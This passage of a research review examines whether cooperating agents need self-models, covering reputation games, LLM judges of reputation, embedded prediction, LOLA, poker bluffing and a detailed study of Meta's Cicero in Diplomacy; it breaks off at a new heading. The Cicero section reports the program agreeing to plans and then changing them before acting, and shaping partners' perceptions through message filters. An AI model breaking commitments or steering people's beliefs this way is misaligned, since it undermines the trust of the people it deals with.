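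Their mathematical argument unintentionally makes a stronger case for self-monitoring. They set out to prove that gossip can support cooperation among self-interested agents if *γ*, the weight that agents give to the next round's payoff relative to this one's, is at least *c*/*b*. Donors in their strategy help anyone whom nobody has reported for refusing, refuse everyone else, and never check their own records. But a donor with one bad report will never receive help again, so it would do better to stop helping others, which it can do only if it knows about the report. The proof leaves out what this donor would save by stopping. It also leaves out Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. Recipients in the proof report every refusal, including a refusal to help a known defector, so a donor with a clean record should help the defector to protect that record.

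This gap in the proof doesn't undermine the experiments, because the agents in them could read the log, see that a recipient had a bad record, and excuse a donor who refused to give to it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a one or a zero, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the digits meant. Even with the convention, several models did worse than with written gossip.

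### Training an agent through its own reputation

Language models are trained on a lot of text about reputations. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, instead train a small neural network that starts without any information that a good reputation is useful. It plays against agents with fixed rules, can give any amount from nothing to a full donation, and rates the donors it meets.

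The difficulty is that an act affects the learner's reward only through other agents. The recipient rates the act, the rating changes the learner's reputation, and later donors respond to that reputation. In Lin and colleagues' method, the learner uses what it can observe to model how the others rate and give. The learner then uses calculus to trace the effect of a small change in its behavior through each step.

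Suppose again that a full donation takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5. The learner considers giving 0.1 more and predicts that the recipient will rate it 0.08 higher. If its reputation is the average of four ratings, this raises its reputation by 0.02. If the next donor then gives 0.03 more, the learner gains 0.15. This is more than the 0.1 it would give up, so training shifts the network toward giving more in that situation.

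During training, the method represents the learner's own reputation and how the learner's behavior changes it. But in the simplest version, the network that chooses how much to give takes only the recipient's reputation as input. Training has already accounted for the effects on the learner's own reputation, so the trained agent can manage its reputation without checking it. Evolution could do something similar by favoring animals whose habits happen to earn them good reputations.

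In the main experiment, the learner played against one agent that always refused and another whose generosity rose with both its own reputation and its partner's. The learner earned about 99% of what full cooperation would have brought. Agents trained with standard methods, which learn from rewards without tracing these steps, ended up giving almost nothing to anyone. So did agents trained with LR2, which adds the agent's reputation to its reward. Rewarding an agent for its reputation was apparently not enough if the agent couldn't work out which acts would improve it.

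This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the learner's information about itself, because the methods also differ in how they learn. All of them did well when the best policy was to treat every partner alike. When each pair met only once in each role, so that the learner had to rely on reputation alone, the new method's earnings fell from 99% to 79% of what full cooperation would earn, and it began giving every donor the same rating.

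One of the fixed opponents, ProudCoop, does consult its own reputation. It gives generously when its reputation is high and stops giving when others haven't praised it, so the learner can get more from it by rating it well. If an agent responds to its own reputation, whoever rates it can influence its behavior. The leading eight mostly avoid this weakness.

### Language models as judges

Language models could also decide who deserves a good reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models with 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. The prompts gave the model's existing opinion of the recipient and asked whether the donor was now good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about how to treat bad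 people.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that judged one another by such rules. Recipients again gained five times what donors gave up, and everyone agreed on each member's reputation. Donors helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing and 51% under image scoring. Most of the models fell between simple standing and image scoring. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and its rule led to almost no cooperation when opinions were private.

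Donors in these simulations followed one of three strategies: always help, always refuse, or help only good recipients. None of these strategies depends on the donor's own reputation, yet cooperation reached 96%. This is good evidence that reputation can sustain cooperation among agents that have no record of their own standing. The simulations didn't test whether such a record would be useful, because no strategy could use one.

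Wei and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro using groups of three. The models judged one player and were told the reputations of all three. Given only this information, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, whoever was in the group, which is close to image scoring. When the researchers explained that refusing can be a justified punishment, the models excused more refusals, but they still usually disapproved of refusing when only one of the other players was bad.

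If judges like these controlled people's reputations, Leimar and Hammerstein's objection would apply again. Refusing to help a defector would damage a donor's reputation, so she would have a reason to track how much damage it could withstand. How much an agent needs to know about its own standing therefore depends partly on how others judge it.

### A self-model or a stable name?

Reputation can't sustain cooperation unless observers can connect an agent's past actions with the agent they meet now. The agent itself doesn't have to make that connection. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, an agent always refused to help and never gossiped. Because it couldn't change its name, reports about it accumulated and the others helped it less and less. This would have happened whether or not it knew what they thought of it.

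The condition from the donation game shows how much a stable name matters. Suppose a defector can appear under a new name in a fraction *r* of his encounters, and donors help anyone they know nothing about. Donors then recognize him with probability *q*(1 − *r*), which has to exceed *c*/*b* for cooperation to hold. If *q* = 0.5 and *c*/*b* = 0.2, cooperation fails once he can appear under a new name in more than 60% of his encounters. Changing names has the same effect as making fewer of his acts visible, one of the information gaps that Kim and Murase (2025) study in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*.

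An agent needs to know which name is its own only if its strategy depends on its own record. A donor using L1 in a population that keeps a public list has to find her own entry on the list, as Agent 7 did. A donor using simple standing needs to look up only the recipient's entry.

The claim that reputation-based cooperation requires self-knowledge therefore fails for the donation game, except that in a minority of cases donors need a record of their own reputation. It fails partly because donors decide and act at the same moment, so they never have to forecast their own conduct. If donors could promise help in advance, and others chose partners by guessing who would keep such promises, a donor might need to predict whether she would keep hers, as the seller did when she offered to pay for repairs.

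## Learning agents that predict one another

Unlike donors in the donation game, agents that predict each other may have to predict their own behavior. Suppose the woman selling her car uses a program to handle the sale, a dealer uses one to buy, and both programs learn from every deal. The selling program tries to predict the dealer's next offer. That offer depends on what the dealer's program predicts the selling program will do, which in turn depends on what the selling program predicts the dealer's program will do. To predict the dealer well, the selling program seems to need to predict its own behavior.

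In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop this thought into the strongest formal case for the requirement claim. They argue that when others are forming beliefs about an agent, it should treat itself as part of the world it is trying to predict. They call such an agent "embedded", as opposed to a "decoupled" agent, which treats its own choices as coming from outside that world.

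### Why mutual prediction is hard

Suppose each program starts with a list of strategies the other might be using, assigns each a probability, and works out its own best response. The first program's best response may not be on the second program's list. If we add it, the second program's beliefs change, and its best response may change to a strategy that isn't on the first program's list. Adding that strategy can cause the same problem again.

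The gaps matter because of the "grain of truth" condition, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in 1993. If an agent's beliefs give the truth some probability above zero, its predictions eventually become accurate. For example, the dealer's program might give the seller's true strategy a probability of 1 in 1,000 and put the rest on a rival strategy that gives each of the seller's actual moves a probability of one half. If the true strategy predicts every move with certainty, each move doubles the odds in its favor, so they are about even after ten moves and about 1,000 to 1 after twenty. If the program had started the true strategy at zero, its probability would have stayed at zero after any number of moves.

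### Predicting one's own actions

An embedded agent considers "universes", each of which specifies how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does. The agent's history is a single sequence in which its actions alternate with its observations. After a history *h*, the agent assigns a probability ρ(*a* | *h*) to each action *a* it might take next, and a probability ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) to each observation *e* that might follow. Meulemans and colleagues call ρ(*a* | *h*) the self-model and ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) the environment model.

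The agent learns from its own actions as well as from its observations. If it does something that a certain universe made unlikely, it gives less weight to that universe and to its predictions about other agents. This is useful when agents resemble each other, as copies of one AI model do. A program that holds out for a higher price in an unfamiliar situation has some evidence that a similar program would too.

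Linking beliefs in this way can make learning faster. Suppose there are 100 equally likely strategies and the agent is sure that the other agent is a copy of itself. It then has 100 possible pairs of strategies to consider, whereas an agent that treated the two as unrelated would have 10,000. The standard upper limit on an agent's total prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability it first gave to the truth, which is 6.6 bits for the first agent and 13.3 for the second. Meulemans and colleagues warn that the actual errors may not differ. They also prove that an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one without them, but only when averaged over the agent's own initial beliefs, so an agent that overestimates how similar others are could still do worse.

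The self-model here is a case of self-prediction. It doesn't require first-person representation, because the designer has fixed which entries in the history are the agent's own actions, much as the designer of Agent 7's pricing script fixed which label the script looked up.

### What reflective oracles add

Embedded agents still need a grain of truth, so the universes they consider must include some with agents as sophisticated as themselves. Meulemans and colleagues get this from a "reflective oracle", which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers that a program can consult, including answers that no program could compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the same oracle.

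Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. Agents that consult it don't have to work through what each thinks the other thinks, because its answers already take this into account.

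Meulemans and colleagues use this device and also build an alternative, whose oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictor. With either one, embedded agents eventually predict themselves and each other correctly.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Being embedded can also change what an agent does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. The table gives the agent's payoff.

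| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent earns 1 more by defecting, so standard game theory recommends defection. But if the twins always make the same choice, they each earn 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, so it cooperates.

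The agent doesn't need to be certain of the match. Let *s* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*s*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 − 2*s*, so cooperating is better if *s* is above 0.75.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know at first that they are copies. Each assigns some probability to facing a copy and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy was drawn independently. With these payoffs, each cooperates once it is more than half sure that it faces a copy. Suppose this probability starts at 10%, and an independently drawn strategy has a 1 in 2 chance of defecting in the first round, 1 in 4 of defecting in the first two, and so on for the few rounds that matter here. The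 probability of a copy rises to 47% after three rounds of mutual defection and to 64% after four, so the agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. If the starting probability were too low, they would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues favor a high starting value because a world with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

This argument relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes, and defecting doesn't cause the twin to defect. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the world, so the agent shouldn't treat its choice as an outside intervention and ignore what the choice reveals. Causal decision theorists can accept that the choice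 is part of the world and still say that it doesn't affect the twin's choice. An agent that follows causal decision theory could predict itself perfectly and still defect. A self-model therefore isn't enough for cooperation here, since the agent also has to use it in a way that many philosophers reject.

### What the theory does and doesn't require

Some of the theory's own results count against the requirement claim. An embedded agent that plans perfectly uses only its environment model to choose an action. Its self-model still becomes accurate, because the agent keeps observing what it does. Agents that plan only a few steps ahead do use the self-model to predict how they will behave afterwards, but they would have the same reason to use it alone in a maze.

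Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if an agent's initial beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about everything else, it behaves exactly like a decoupled agent. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had used reflective oracles to give decoupled agents a grain of truth. Those agents' hypotheses about their environment can include other agents that model them, so in some sense they represent how others see them. But they don't have to predict their own actions or treat themselves as part of the world, so consistent mutual prediction doesn't require an embedded self-model. The theory better supports the narrower claim that an agent needs to represent itself and others together to benefit from knowing how similar they are.

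The theory is also so idealized that no computer could run its agents. They all consult the same oracle, so they have in effect agreed in advance on how to resolve the regress. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical version will lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much worse it would then perform. Even the ideal agents can get stuck. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behavior would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, so it never departs and never finds out that the belief was wrong.

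Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a transformer trained on records of agents predicting each other could play a role like the oracle's. It would produce a prediction directly, without simulating how the agents reason about each other's reasoning. Real systems may well avoid the regress this way, but nothing would guarantee that the transformer's predictions were consistent.

### Stopping after a few steps

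Most methods for predicting other agents do not lead to the regress. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of such methods, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and predicts something about that agent, such as its next action or its goal. The model need not include the agent using it. In "fictitious play", which dates from 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as it has in the past. This assumption can fail when the other player is also learning, but many later methods allow for opponents that change.

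Other methods represent what the opponent thinks, but only to a fixed depth. The best-known framework is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi set out in 2005. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as it observes more. In the interactive version, the state also includes the other agent's beliefs and way of deciding. A level 0 agent treats others as part of the environment. A level 1 agent models others as level 0, a level 2 agent models them as level 1 or below, and so on.

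In a soccer penalty kick, a level-0 kicker shoots to her favorite side, the left. A level-1 goalkeeper expects this and dives to that side. A level-2 kicker expects the dive and shoots right. Her model of the goalkeeper includes the goalkeeper's false model of her as someone who always shoots left. She doesn't need to believe that model or use it to predict her own shot.

Stopping at a fixed level makes the problem finite, though each level adds a lot of computation. It also prevents an agent from considering that its opponent might be as sophisticated as it is. Two level-2 agents, for example, each wrongly take the other to be at level 1 or below. Their beliefs may then lack the grain of truth that Meulemans and colleagues wanted to secure. This may not matter much against people, since experiments in economics suggest that most people stop after a step or two of this reasoning.

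### What a poker program has to know about itself

Poker programs can handle mutual prediction without choosing a level. ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook described in 2020, works with "public belief states". Each one gives the probability of every hand each player might hold, as estimated by an observer who has seen all the bets and knows both players' strategies but can't see any private cards.

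Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which players can't see even their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each card she might have. A referee then looks at her card and picks an action using the probabilities she announced for it. This game is strategically equivalent to the ordinary one, but the players have no private information, so a program can plan ahead much as it would in chess. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, over 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, winning an average of about 0.17 big blinds (a forced bet) per hand.

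A public belief state includes probabilities for the program's own hand because the opponent can't see that hand, even though the program can. The program calculates these probabilities from how likely it would have been to make the same bets with each hand it might have held.

For example, suppose the pot in a betting game contains 1, and a player can bet 1 or give up. She is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which will win, or a weak hand, which will lose. She always bets with strong hands. If she also bets with half of her weak hands, then out of every four hands she bets, on average, on two strong ones and one weak one, so an opponent who sees a bet is two-thirds sure that she is strong. If he calls, he loses 1 two-thirds of the time and wins 2 (the pot and her bet) one-third of the time. Calling averages zero, the same as folding, so he is indifferent between them.

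| Weak hands she bets with | Chance that a bet is strong | Opponent's best response | Her average winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Fold | 0.50 |
| Half | 67% | Call or fold | 0.75 |
| All | 50% | Call | 0.50 |

To find the best bluffing rate, a poker player has to know what she would do with hands she doesn't hold. When she has a weak hand, for example, her decision depends on how often she would bet with a strong one. If she would bet with only half of her strong hands, she should bluff with only a quarter of her weak ones, so that two-thirds of her bets still come from strong hands. This requires her to predict her own behavior in other situations, but it doesn't require a general self-model. She needs only a list of how often she bets with each hand, and that list wouldn't help her decide whether to promise repairs on a car.

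She may not even need the list, because she could follow a bluffing rate that someone else had worked out, without knowing why it was right. If her opponent wrongly thinks she never bluffs, she should bet with every weak hand and win 1 per hand until he catches on. She needs only a record of how often he folds to exploit his mistake.

Brown and colleagues' approach works best in two-player games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. In these games, a balanced strategy protects a player whatever the opponent does, so she can compute it without knowing anything about him. She has no such guarantee in bargaining, where a buyer and a seller can both gain from a deal and the best offer depends on which of many possible strategies the other is following.

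### Shaping how another agent learns

In the methods described so far, an agent predicts what another agent will do. Jakob Foerster and colleagues' LOLA (*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2018) also accounts for how the other agent will learn from what happens.

Suppose a partner can give up 1 so that a learner gains 5, and the learner can then return the favor on the same terms. The partner helps with probability *y*, and the learner returns favors with probability *x*. The learner's average payoff is *V*₁ = *y*(5 − *x*), and the partner's is *V*₂ = *y*(5*x* − 1).

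An ordinary learner adjusts *x* in whichever direction raises *V*₁ while treating *y* as fixed. The slope of *V*₁ with respect to *x* is −*y*, so the learner returns fewer and fewer favors. Once *x* is below 0.2, the partner no longer benefits from helping and learns to stop, which leaves both with nothing.

LOLA adds a second term to the slope:

∂*V*₁/∂*x* + *η* (∂*V*₁/∂*y*)(∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y*)

Here *η* is the size of the partner's learning step. The factor ∂*V*₁/∂*y* is how much the learner gains when the partner helps more often, and ∂²*V*₂/∂*x*∂*y* is how much returning more favors strengthens the partner's incentive to help. If *x* and *y* are both 0.5, the ordinary slope is −0.5 and the added term is *η* × 4.5 × 5 = 22.5*η*. With *η* = 0.1, the total is 1.75, so the learner returns more favors and the partner learns to help more.

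Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scored −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged about −1.1 per round, mostly by learning something close to tit for tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged about −2.

LOLA uses the learner's own strategy to calculate how changing it would affect the partner, but only during training. Once trained, an agent that plays tit for tat needs to remember only its partner's last move. Lin and colleagues' method for learning to manage a reputation also traces the agent's effects on others only during training.

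LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA learners meet, each models the other incorrectly. Meulemans and colleagues cite this kind of inconsistency as a reason to want a theory of mutual prediction. But the LOLA learners cooperated anyway, so consistent beliefs about each other evidently aren't necessary for cooperation, at least in a game this simple.

More recently, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a wide variety of partners. The agents were built on sequence models, the type of network that underlies language models. They learned to adjust to an unfamiliar partner within a single episode, without further changes to their weights. The method does not require specifying how partners learn or dividing the agents into simple learners and others that anticipate them.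 Weis and colleagues see this as a path to cooperation that could scale up, because it needs only standard training and varied partners.

### Using oneself as a model of others

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that, unlike LOLA, infer the other agent's goal. They do this by working out what goal they would have if they had acted as the other agent did. According to Goldman's simulation theory, people understand each other in much the same way.

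Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess about the other player's goal, and produces an action. To make the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the guess until the network would probably have produced the move the other player just made. It usually makes ten adjustments per move.

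In one game, two agents competed to collect ingredients for different recipes, with too few ingredients for both to finish. Raileanu and colleagues' agents won about 75–80% of games against three kinds of rivals, which won about 15–20%. One kind of rival ignored the opponent's goal, and the other two learned to predict the opponent's next action. But an agent that was told the opponent's goal beat Raileanu and colleagues' agents by a wide margin. Across three games, their agents correctly inferred the other agent's goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

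Predicting a partner's actions was a poor substitute for inferring its goal in a cooperative game where two agents collected coins of three colors. They gained points for coins in either agent's assigned color and lost points for coins in the third. Agents trained to predict their partner's actions did so correctly about half the time, but they collected as many coins of the third color as of their partner's. Raileanu and colleagues' agents, which inferred their partner's goal, collected more of their partner's color than of the third.

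The method assumes that others are like oneself. In a third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through. An agent could interpret a partner in either role only after learning to play that role itself. The method's advantage over the other methods was smaller in this game.

These results don't show that the benefit came from using oneself as the model. Raileanu and colleagues' agents also differed from their rivals by explicitly guessing the other player's goal. An agent that made the same kind of guess with a separate network, trained only on other players, might have done as well.

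The agents also don't consider how others see them. When an agent runs its network from the other player's position, it enters its own true goal in place of the other player's guess about it. It therefore assumes the other player already knows its goal, although the other player was often still inferring it. A bargaining agent that made this assumption couldn't bluff on purpose, because it would expect its opponent to recognize every bluff.

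### Looking inside trained agents

Raileanu and colleagues designed each of their agents to use its own policy as a model of others. ReBeL likewise calculates, by design, what it would do with other hands. Because these self-models were built in, the programs show that a self-model can be useful, but not that social life leads agents to form one.

Weis and colleagues' agents come closer to supporting the requirement claim, because nobody built in a method for modeling partners. But skillful play is weak evidence of a self-model, since an agent could adapt well just by learning which response works best against each type of partner.

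Researchers can look for a self-model more directly by "probing". They record a network's internal activity and train a simple program, the probe, to read some fact from it. In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2018), Tambet Matiisen and colleagues probed agents that had to spread out and cover different landmarks. A probe could predict from one agent's activity which landmark another agent would cover. This is evidence that training can lead agents to represent each other's aims, but not that they represent how others see them. A probe alone also can't show that an agent uses the information the probe finds.

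In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues probed an agent that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They could predict from the agent's internal activity which squares it would step on and where it would push the boxes. By altering this activity, they could often make the agent follow a different plan. The agent was therefore using a forecast of its own actions, which nobody had designed it to make.

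If an agent can learn to predict itself while playing Sokoban, a single-player game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, then finding self-prediction in an agent trained to bargain wouldn't show that bargaining produced it. Researchers would need to compare the bargaining agent with a similar agent trained on an equally difficult task without partners, and see whether the bargaining agent also represented what its partners expected it to do.

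## Cicero: what a negotiating Diplomacy program represented about itself

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, which negotiated with people in ordinary English. Researchers usually have to probe a trained agent to find out what it represents, but Cicero's designers built it from separate parts and published what each part did. Although Cicero is old and its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, it is a good historical test of the requirement claim because it had to bargain, cooperate and persuade.

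### How Diplomacy works

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centers on a map. Anyone who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and equal forces block each other, so players rarely get far alone. Nothing enforces their agreements. France can promise to leave the English Channel and attack instead, much as the woman selling her car could refuse to pay for repairs, but France has to deal with England again next turn.

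### One turn, step by step

In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero is playing France and has just asked England to end their fight. It first predicts what every player will do. A neural network trained on human games takes the board, the recent orders and the conversation as input, and estimates how likely a person is to give each set of orders.

A network that only imitates human players is too easily misled by another player's false claim about what it agreed to do. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that is playing England and has a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but the network now has an 85% chance of sending the army there. In human games, people mostly send such thanks after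 a real agreement, so the network treats the message as a sign of one.

Cicero therefore combined imitation with self-interest, using a method called piKL. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π (a probability for each possible set of orders) to maximize

*U* = *u*(π) − λ *D*(π‖τ)

Here *u* is the player's expected score, τ is the policy that the imitation network predicts, and *D* measures how far the player's policy π departs from τ. A larger λ keeps the player closer to human habit. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score.

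Suppose England has agreed to the truce and the imitation network gives it a 10% chance of attacking anyway. Attacking would raise its expected share of the final score by 0.05 (an average share is one seventh, or about 0.14). If λ is 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 12%. If λ is 0.001, an attack is virtually certain. Cicero gave equal weight to six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, so its average prediction here is about 60%.

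Cicero next chose the orders that did best against the moves it predicted. In Bakhtin and colleagues' example, when England agreed to the truce, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would leave the Channel, and it pulled back its fleet. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted an attack and kept fighting.

Cicero then formed an "intent", the planned actions for itself and the player it was writing to. For itself, it used the action it currently planned to take, so its messages were mostly honest when it sent them. For the other player, it picked whichever reasonably likely action would help Cicero most. The language model turned the intent into a message, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, so it could agree to something and then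 change its plan before the turn ended.

### What others expected of Cicero

To predict England's moves, Cicero, playing France, also had to predict what England would expect France to do. The method computed both players' policies together, each as a response to the other, so it produced a policy for Cicero as England might see it. Cicero also varied its own λ in this calculation, because England couldn't know what type of player it was facing.

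Cicero did this separately for each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. If Cicero, playing France, had secretly agreed with Germany to attack England, the agreement didn't affect its prediction of what England expected, so it could plan the attack while predicting that England expected peace. England's expectation is about France's moves and not about anyone's mind, so Cicero's prediction of it isn't a second-order belief on the stricter count, though it is more than a tally of how often people accept an offer.

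The filters used expectations too. One used a model that predicted Cicero's action from the conversation, and checked whether a proposed message would make the planned action less likely under that model. Brown and colleagues say this helps "reinforce the partner's perception that the agent will take its intended action". Another filter predicted how the recipient would act after reading each of eight possible messages. If the messages differed enough in value to Cicero, it discarded the worst three. The recipient's predicted policy therefore did depend on what Cicero said, but in this calculation the recipient couldn't adjust to Cicero's actual plan because it wouldn't know it.

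This is a narrow form of self-prediction, since it covers one turn and consists only of probabilities for moves. Like Agent 7's pricing script, Cicero had a fixed role and didn't need first-person representation.

### What was missing

Cicero never estimated how much each player trusted it. It used the same six values of λ for everyone, whatever their record or its own. Past betrayals could still affect its predictions indirectly, because the imitation network took recent orders and conversation as input. If Cicero was playing France and England complained that France had lied, the network might predict that England would attack. But Cicero kept no running record of its standing with England, so it had only the less demanding grade of self-model, a little self-prediction.

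Cicero also couldn't estimate how breaking a promise would hurt it later. Its network for valuing future positions took the board and recent orders as input, but not the conversation. Suppose Cicero attacks England in two games that are identical except that it promised peace in only one. The network would give both resulting positions the same value, although the betrayed player would probably be harder to deal with.

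Cicero slightly preferred actions that fitted what it had said. It added 0.003 × log τ(*a*) to the value of each action, where τ is the imitation network's prediction for Cicero itself. An action ten times less likely on that prediction had to be worth about 0.007 more of the final score to make up the difference. This adjustment mostly broke near-ties and did not depend on how much trust Cicero would lose.

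Cicero's plans for later turns are even further from what the seller needs when she promises to pay for repairs. To save time, Cicero took these plans from a network that imitated human players. If it told England what it would do next spring, it was describing what a human player might do, without having checked whether its own planner would choose the same moves.

Cicero also had no integrated self-model connecting its conversations. In fast games, a separate machine handled the messages to each player, independently of the others. Intents described only moves, so Cicero couldn't plan to ask a question, explain itself or reveal a secret, though its language model might do these things by imitation.

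### The 2022 games

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Talking seems to have helped Cicero coordinate with other players. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero would have given before each negotiation with those it gave afterwards. After negotiation, about 2.6 support orders per game to or from Cicero matched the supported player's actual move, up from about 2.1. The human players in those games averaged 3.5.

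Cicero's success is harder to attribute to what it said. In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0%, compared with 13.7% when it was silent. But it scored 35.5% when its messages weren't tied to its plans. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so sending more messages was enough to get them to cooperate. Brown and colleagues accept that this makes the imitators a poor test of dialogue.

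### The 2024 reassessment

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's communication more directly. They ran 24 games, with over 200 player-hours of human play, and Cicero won 20. That count overstates its advantage because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would be expected to win about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. But with several powers, Cicero also did much better than people playing the same power. As Austria, for instance, it averaged 7.9 supply centers at the end of the game, while people averaged 1.0.

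Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned moves before negotiating, then compared those plans with the moves they were asked to make and the moves they made. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient hadn't planned the move but then made it.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
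| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero was about half as persuasive as human players when messaging humans. It broke fewer commitments than they did, although only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. A player that tracked its own credibility might have noticed this gap and tried to close it.

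People also admitted to more lies when writing to Cicero (273) than to each other (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other, so the difference is smaller when lies are measured as a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, at about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people.

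Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Cicero's wins to strategy. In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three could send messages. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centers on average, and the uncertainty range included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Talking could still be useful against people, since the copies of Cicero may have been hard to persuade, as the table suggests.

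### Did Cicero need a better self-model?

Cicero negotiated well enough to beat most league players with a very small self-model, which covered what its partners expected it to do and was rebuilt every turn. Concluding from the 2022 results that strategic dialogue doesn't require a self-model would therefore go a little too far, but it would be closer to the truth than concluding from the 2024 results that Cicero persuaded people poorly because it lacked one.

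However, Cicero didn't need much more to play in the league. Usernames were hidden, so nobody could carry a grudge from one game to the next. Games ended after at most 16 movement turns, with five minutes to negotiate each one, so a bad reputation had little time to hurt a player. Players also weren't told that a particular opponent was a program, so Cicero benefited from whatever trust they gave human strangers. In earlier games without dialogue, some people had tried to identify Meta's program so that they could attack it.

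Imitating people may also have reduced Cicero's need for a self-model. Its language model learned from nearly 13 million messages between people, many of whom must have thought about how they would come across. It could copy their reassurances without working out why anyone needed reassuring. Cicero used reinforcement learning only for versions of the game without dialogue, although Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, count "natural-language negotiation" among the things that reinforcement learning can master. Because Cicero learned to talk by imitation, its success doesn't show what an agent would need if it had to learn to negotiate from scratch.

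The 2024 results have the opposite problem. Players knew that at least one opponent was a program, and they became good at telling which. They may have ignored its suggestions because they distrusted programs, or because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge if they let it down. Its messages may also have been less clear or less friendly than a person's. Any of these could explain its weak persuasion, even if it had a self-model.

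Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to guess who was human as the games went on, so one could check whether Cicero persuaded people better when they thought it was human. A more direct test would give one version of Cicero an estimate of how much each player trusts it, and compare that version with the original in anonymous games. If the new version persuaded more people, that would show that a reputation record helps, but not that a negotiator needs an integrated self-model.

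### Later language-model players

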